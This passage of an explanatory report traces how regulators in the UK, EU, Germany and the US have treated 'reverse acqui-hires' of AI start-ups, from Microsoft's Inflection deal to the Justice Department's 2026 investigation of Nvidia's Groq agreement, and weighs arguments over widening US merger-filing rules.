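The deal fell below the thresholds for notification to the European Commission, and the companies did not notify it in any EU member state. In July 2024 the Commission tried to obtain jurisdiction through Article 22 of the EU Merger Regulation, which lets member states ask it to examine a merger that affects trade between them and threatens to significantly affect competition in their territory. The Commission invited such requests, and seven member states submitted them, according to its statement (European Commission, 2024).

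On 3 September, the day before the CMA announced its clearance, the EU Court of Justice ruled on the gene-sequencing company Illumina's purchase of Grail, which develops cancer tests. The Commission had reviewed that merger after referrals from countries that could not review it themselves. The court held that member states can refer a deal only if they can review it under their own merger rules. The Star's *No merger scrutiny of Microsoft's hiring of Inflection staff, EU says* (2024) reported that the judges also barred the Commission from encouraging such referrals. Critics had called the practice overreach, while the Commission argued that it needed to catch large companies that buy start-ups to shut them down.

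All seven countries withdrew their requests, and on 18 September the European Commission announced that it would take no decision, but it stated that the deal was a "concentration", the EU term for a merger. It considered that Microsoft had obtained everything necessary to take over Inflection's position in foundation models and chatbots. It added that the remaining company had announced a move to a different activity, its AI studio. The Commission's description is broader than the CMA's, which required only that part of Inflection's business had moved. In July, the Commission had also taken the preliminary view that the deal met all the criteria for a referral, including the threat to competition, but it never tested this view in a full review.

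The ruling left a gap for countries whose merger rules depend on turnover, since a start-up can be valuable long before it earns much. The ACM called for a power to "call in" smaller deals that looked problematic, so that it could review them itself or refer them to the Commission.

### The German finding

After the Commission withdrew, Germany's competition authority, the Bundeskartellamt, had to decide whether it could examine the deal under national law. It examined the contracts between the two companies and between Microsoft and Inflection's shareholders, and concluded in *Taking over employees may be subject to merger control in Germany* (2024), published on 29 November, that Microsoft had carried out a de facto takeover of Inflection. Like the CMA, it looked at the economic result. But it based its conclusion on the staff and the intellectual property terms together, and did not say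 whether the staff alone would have been enough.

Until recently, the German authority did not think it could review such hirings, according to Wolters Kluwer's *Microsoft/Inflection*.

Germany has a merger review threshold based on the value of a transaction, which can cover start-ups with little turnover. The Bundeskartellamt found that Microsoft had paid more than €400 million, enough to meet it. This finding also officially supports the reported size of the payment. The authority's president, Andreas Mundt, said the value threshold would allow it to review deals of this kind and prohibit them if necessary. But the target must also have substantial operations in Germany, whatever the price, and Pi had too few users there. The authority therefore closed the case without assessing the effect on competition.

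## Later deals of the same form and the response of US agencies

Within five months of Microsoft's announcement, Amazon and Google had each made a similar deal with an AI start-up. By the end of 2025, the largest payment for such a deal was more than 20 times what Microsoft had reportedly paid. The table lists the best-known reverse acqui-hires. Most of its details come from the senators' letter of February 2026 (Office of Senator Elizabeth Warren, 2026). Amazon and Google did not publish what they paid for Adept and Character.AI, so those two sums come from press reports.

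| Deal | Reported sum | Who moved | Licence | Company left behind | US agency action |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft and Inflection, March 2024 | About $650 million | Suleyman, Simonyan and almost all the staff | Non-exclusive, all its AI technology | Turned to business customers under Sean White | FTC inquiry, no public outcome |
| Amazon and Adept, June 2024 | About $330 million | The co-founders | Adept's technology | Continued as a separate company | Informal FTC inquiry |
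| Google and Character.AI, August 2024 | About $2.7 billion | The co-founders | Character.AI's models | Continued to run its chatbots | Justice Department investigation, open in February 2026 |
| Google and Windsurf, July 2025 | $2.4 billion | Chief executive Varun Mohan, co-founder Douglas Chen and the research team | Non-exclusive, AI coding technology | Cognition AI bought the rest the same month | None reported |
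| Nvidia and Groq, December 2025 | $17 billion or $20 billion | Founder Jonathan Ross, president Sunny Madra and other staff | Non-exclusive, chip technology | Still operating, under Simon Edwards | Justice Department investigation |

The Inflection team's work at Microsoft has changed since 2024. In November 2025 Suleyman announced a new team at Microsoft to pursue superintelligence, with Simonyan as its chief scientist. In March 2026 Microsoft put another executive in charge of Copilot and left Suleyman to concentrate on building models.

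The companies left behind have fared differently. Windsurf found a buyer for what remained within weeks, so a company can still have value after its leaders and researchers leave. Nvidia also made a smaller deal of this kind before its deal with Groq. In September 2025 it paid more than $900 million to license Enfabrica's technology for connecting large numbers of AI chips and to hire its chief executive, according to a CNBC report that Warren and Blumenthal (2026) cite in a letter to Nvidia.

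Unlike Microsoft in its March 2024 deal, Meta bought stock in its June 2025 deal with Scale AI, which prepares data for training AI models. Meta paid more than $14 billion for 49% of the company and hired its chief executive, Alexandr Wang, to lead a new research laboratory. The HSR Act covers voting shares, so whether Meta had to file could depend on the rights attached to its stake. Section 7 of the Clayton Act covers stock purchases whether or not the shares carry votes.

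Scale AI is the clearest case of harm to a company left behind. According to the senators' letter, Google, which was Scale AI's largest customer, and many other customers cut ties because they saw the company as effectively part of a competitor. Within weeks Scale AI cut 200 employees and stopped working with 500 contractors. However, customers left because Meta had taken a stake in the company, and a buyer that only licenses technology and hires people takes no stake. The case is therefore weaker evidence about the other deals than the senators imply by grouping them together.

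### The warnings of early 2026

Senators first wrote to the agencies about these deals in July 2024, and their letter prompted the FTC's informal inquiry into Amazon and Adept. The FTC made public statements much more often in 2026.

On 15 January, FTC commissioner Mark Meador told a conference in California that the agency could examine talent acquisitions even when the companies had not filed for review. He warned against "creative deal structures" meant to avoid notification, according to Bloomberg Law's *Talent Acquisitions Can Face FTC Scrutiny Under Merger Laws* (2026). Meador was announcing an interest in using a power the agencies already had under the Clayton Act.

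The FTC's chair, Andrew Ferguson, discussed the deals in a Bloomberg interview published the next day. He said the FTC was "beginning to look very closely at how these things work" and might need to issue more guidance, as Mintz reported. He also said no single rule could settle when hiring a team becomes a reportable acquisition, and that formal rulemaking might not be the best solution.

Senators Warren, Wyden and Blumenthal wrote to both agencies on 4 February. They called the Meta, Google and Nvidia deals "de facto mergers" and asked the agencies to block or reverse any that violated antitrust law. They also wrote that Ferguson had announced the FTC would investigate such deals, although Ferguson's words, as quoted by Mintz, are more guarded.

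On March 19, an FTC official warned technology companies that failing to file for high-value mass hirings could violate both the HSR Act and the Clayton Act (Kowarski, 2026, *Reverse acqui-hires may require US notification, FTC official warns*). A week later, the agency's top antitrust official said that reverse acqui-hires appeared designed solely to avoid merger reporting (Koenig, 2026, *FTC Antitrust Head Cites Acquihire 'Tension' With Deal Rule*).

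Even if the second official was right about the companies' motives, the avoidance rule would also require the deals to be reportable in substance, which is harder to prove.

### "Intact but not competitively viable"

The FTC and the Justice Department took up that difficulty on 25 March, in the FTC's *Request for Public Comment Regarding Making Improvements to the Premerger Notification*. The immediate reason for the request was that a federal court in Texas had in February struck down the longer filing form that the FTC introduced in 2025. On 19 March an appeals court refused to keep the form in force while the FTC appealed. The agencies went back to the old form and asked the public how to improve on the new one. They also raised questions about which deals companies should have to report at all.

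The agencies wrote that they had seen an increase in unreported transactions with "the practical effect of eliminating a market participant". Some combined licences with acqui-hires or reverse acqui-hires and left the target and its parent "intact but not competitively viable". After such a deal, the start-up still exists and owns its technology, but it no longer puts much pressure on its rivals.

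That description focuses on what the start-up can still do rather than on what the buyer received. The existing HSR test depends on whether stock or assets have changed hands, but a start-up can keep all its stock and assets and still lose the people it needs to compete. The term "Acquired Person" also implies that an acquisition took place, which is the point in dispute.

The agencies said they were evaluating changes to the form and the rules to deal with acqui-hires, reverse acqui-hires and some non-exclusive licences. One question in the request is whether the current rules "adequately capture" such deals. This is in some tension with the warning of 19 March that companies may already be breaking the law by not filing, because the agencies would have less reason to consider changing the rules if they clearly covered the deals. A defendant could use the request to argue that it had no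 clear notice of a duty to file.

### The case against wider reporting, and the reply

Comments were due by 26 May. The Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a trade group, was among the opponents. It has a direct interest in the result because its members would bear much of the cost of a wider filing duty. CCIA argues that the HSR Act does not authorise the agencies to demand filings for these deals. It says that labour is not an asset, that a non-exclusive licence does not transfer one, and that combining the two does not make a deal reportable.

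CCIA also defends the deals on economic grounds, arguing that they can give a struggling start-up a "soft landing" and keep its specialists working in the field when the company cannot grow on its own. It adds that the deals often release employees from non-compete agreements, which increases competition for workers, and that the start-up usually keeps its technology and can license it to the buyer's rivals. The soft-landing argument fits Inflection fairly well, since the company had no effective business model and needed far more money.

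CCIA has weaker evidence that the deals are harmless. It relies on the FTC's 2021 study of unreported technology acquisitions and January 2025 staff report on AI partnerships, neither of which found systemic harm. But the 2021 study covers acquisitions only through 2019, before the current AI deals began, and the 2025 report barely mentions them.

The group's most practical objection is that companies could not apply a test based on viability. Companies must know before closing whether they have to file, but cannot reliably predict whether a start-up will remain competitive or which employees are the "core" of its business. The FTC could instead use measurable triggers, such as the share of staff the buyer hires together with the size of the licence fee, but it would still have to explain how the buyer acquires an asset in such a deal.

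The International Center for Law & Economics (ICLE), a research centre in Portland, Oregon, reaches a similar conclusion. It cites a provision of the Clayton Act that human labour "is not a commodity or article of commerce". ICLE argues that an employer never acquires workers, because it offers terms they may accept or reject. ICLE and CCIA both cite HSF Kramer's analysis on the avoidance rule, so their agreement on it adds little independent support.

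Wider filing duties would also cost companies money. By ICLE's count, the agencies demanded more information on an average of only 2.7% of reported deals from 2004 to 2024, so most filers would pay for a review that leads to no further inquiry. The Texas court struck down the 2025 form on similar grounds, because the FTC had not shown that the form's benefits outweighed its costs.

ICLE concedes, however, that the agencies can still use Section 7 of the Clayton Act against a licence that is non-exclusive only on paper and eliminates a competitor. The remaining dispute is mainly about whether the agencies should learn of such deals in advance.

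Warren and Blumenthal argue that Groq's technology is worth less to other licensees without its key staff. This is also a reply to the argument that the start-up can still license to the buyer's rivals. They quote an analyst at The Motley Fool, an investment website, who wrote that "all advancements in Groq's tech" would now happen at Nvidia. If the analyst is right, Groq's freedom to license its current designs will matter less each year. That forecast would be wrong, though, if Groq rebuilt its engineering team.

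Timing is the stronger reason for wanting advance notice, which would let the agencies act while the team was still together. A court can order a company to sell a factory or a subsidiary much more easily than it can send hundreds of engineers back to a former employer. This weakens CCIA's argument that the agencies already have enough tools, including subpoenas and lawsuits after the fact. The difficulty of reversing a hire supports changing the law, but it does not show that the HSR Act as written already allows the agencies to require notice.

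### The rule that the FTC planned for the end of 2026

The FTC told the appeals court on 18 May 2026 that it aimed to publish any proposed rule by the end of the calendar year, according to DLA Piper's *Pre-2025 HSR rules to stay in place for now* (2026). The court then put the appeal on hold. As far as public reports show, the FTC had not published a proposal by early December.

Even a proposal published on time would not change filing duties soon, because the agency must take and answer public comments before it issues a final rule. The law firm A&O Shearman expects a new form to take effect in early to mid-2028. The firm adds in *The HSR rollercoaster* that the proposal may leave out subjects raised in the request for comment. The FTC's 2023 proposal, for instance, would have required information about labour markets, but the final rule dropped this requirement.

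The firm also thinks the agencies face an "uphill battle" on reverse acqui-hires, since any general rule must be flexible enough to cover new structures without becoming arbitrary. The FTC has widened the reporting rules for licences before, through amendments on exclusive pharmaceutical patent rights that took effect about 16 months after it proposed them. Those amendments are only a limited precedent for covering non-exclusive rights.

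### The investigation of Nvidia and Groq

Meanwhile, the Justice Department was investigating the largest of the deals, Nvidia's agreement with Groq, under the existing rules. On 9 September 2026 the New York Times reported, citing two people familiar with the matter, that the department was examining whether Nvidia had structured the agreement to avoid antitrust scrutiny (summarised in Reuters' *DOJ probes Nvidia’s licensing deal with AI startup Groq, NYT reports*, 2026). The department opened the investigation shortly after the companies announced the deal in December 2025 and has sent Nvidia a formal request for information.

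Nvidia replied that the Groq story was "a prime example of the American system working as designed". It said the system promoted innovation, rewarded entrepreneurs and benefited consumers. Stanciuc (2026) points out in *The Justice Department is investigating whether Nvidia structured its Groq deal* that Nvidia defended the result of the deal but did not say why the companies chose its structure. Warren and Blumenthal had asked Nvidia that question in March.

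The senators put the price at $20 billion, the figure CNBC had reported on the day of the announcement, while Reuters put it at $17 billion. Nvidia (2026) states in its annual report that it paid $13 billion at closing and owed another $4 billion within a year, so $17 billion is the better figure for the price under the agreement. The higher figure may include something that Nvidia accounts for separately, such as pay for the new employees, but the senators do not explain the difference in either letter.

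In the annual report, Nvidia also valued Groq's developed technology at $2.5 billion and recorded $14.4 billion as goodwill, the part of a purchase price that a company cannot assign to specific assets. It attributed the goodwill mainly to the workforce and the future development of the licensed technology. By Nvidia's accounting, about 85% of the value lay outside the technology Groq already had.

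This helps the critics, who say that the licence and the hiring make sense only together. Under US accounting rules, a company records goodwill when it acquires a business, so Nvidia accounted for the deal much as the critics describe it. But the HSR Act uses different definitions, and Nvidia states in the same note that it bought no equity, existing products or customer contracts. It can argue that it paid mostly for people, whom the Act does not cover.

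Harm to competition would probably be easier to argue in Groq's case than in that of Inflection, which the CMA had found to be a minor competitor. Groq designed chips for inference (running AI models after training) and competed with Nvidia, which held roughly 90% of the market for high-end data centre graphics processors, according to the senators' figures. OpenAI had reportedly considered using Groq's chips, but the talks ended after the Nvidia deal, and OpenAI later agreed to buy inference capacity from Nvidia.

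Peddie's *Nvidia makes a dramatic, gigantic acquisition-licensing deal with Groq* reported that Groq's cloud service was continuing under Edwards, the new chief executive, and the Free Press Journal's *US Justice Department Probes Nvidia's Licensing Deal With Groq* described the company as still operating independently in September 2026. Nvidia announced a processor based on Groq's designs in March 2026 and reported by August that the product, Groq 3 LPX, was in full production. Customers may benefit from how quickly the chips reached production, but they now buy them from the company that Groq had been trying to displace.

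According to the Times, the department could seek a fine but is unlikely to try to unwind the deal. At the 2024 maximum daily rate, the fine for a violation lasting from the announcement to the Times report would be about $13 million, less than 0.1% of $17 billion. The threat of a fine alone is therefore unlikely to discourage such deals.

### Whether Inflection set a precedent

The Inflection deal set a commercial precedent, and later buyers used its main elements. Google and Amazon made their deals in the months after the press reported the FTC's inquiry, and Nvidia made a far more expensive one after 18 more months without enforcement. These buyers and their lawyers had probably studied Microsoft's deal.

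The evidence that later buyers copied the Inflection deal is circumstantial. They all wanted scarce specialists quickly and had reason to avoid a long review, so they could have arrived at similar terms independently. CCIA says that technology companies have combined hiring with licensing since the 2000s, but the 2013 law review article it cites is about ordinary acqui-hires and does not show that deals on Inflection's terms were already common.

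The deal set no legal precedent in the United States, because the FTC's inquiry led to no published decision or court ruling. The inquiry does not prevent either agency from suing over a later deal. CCIA noted in its comments that the agencies had brought no enforcement action against deals of this form, which may have reassured buyers.

The CMA found that a team can be an enterprise, but its decision applied a UK statute and does not bind US agencies or courts. The Justice Department's investigation of Nvidia could lead to the first US ruling on a reverse acqui-hire, but only if the department sues and the case does not end in a settlement, as the dispute with Canon and Toshiba did.
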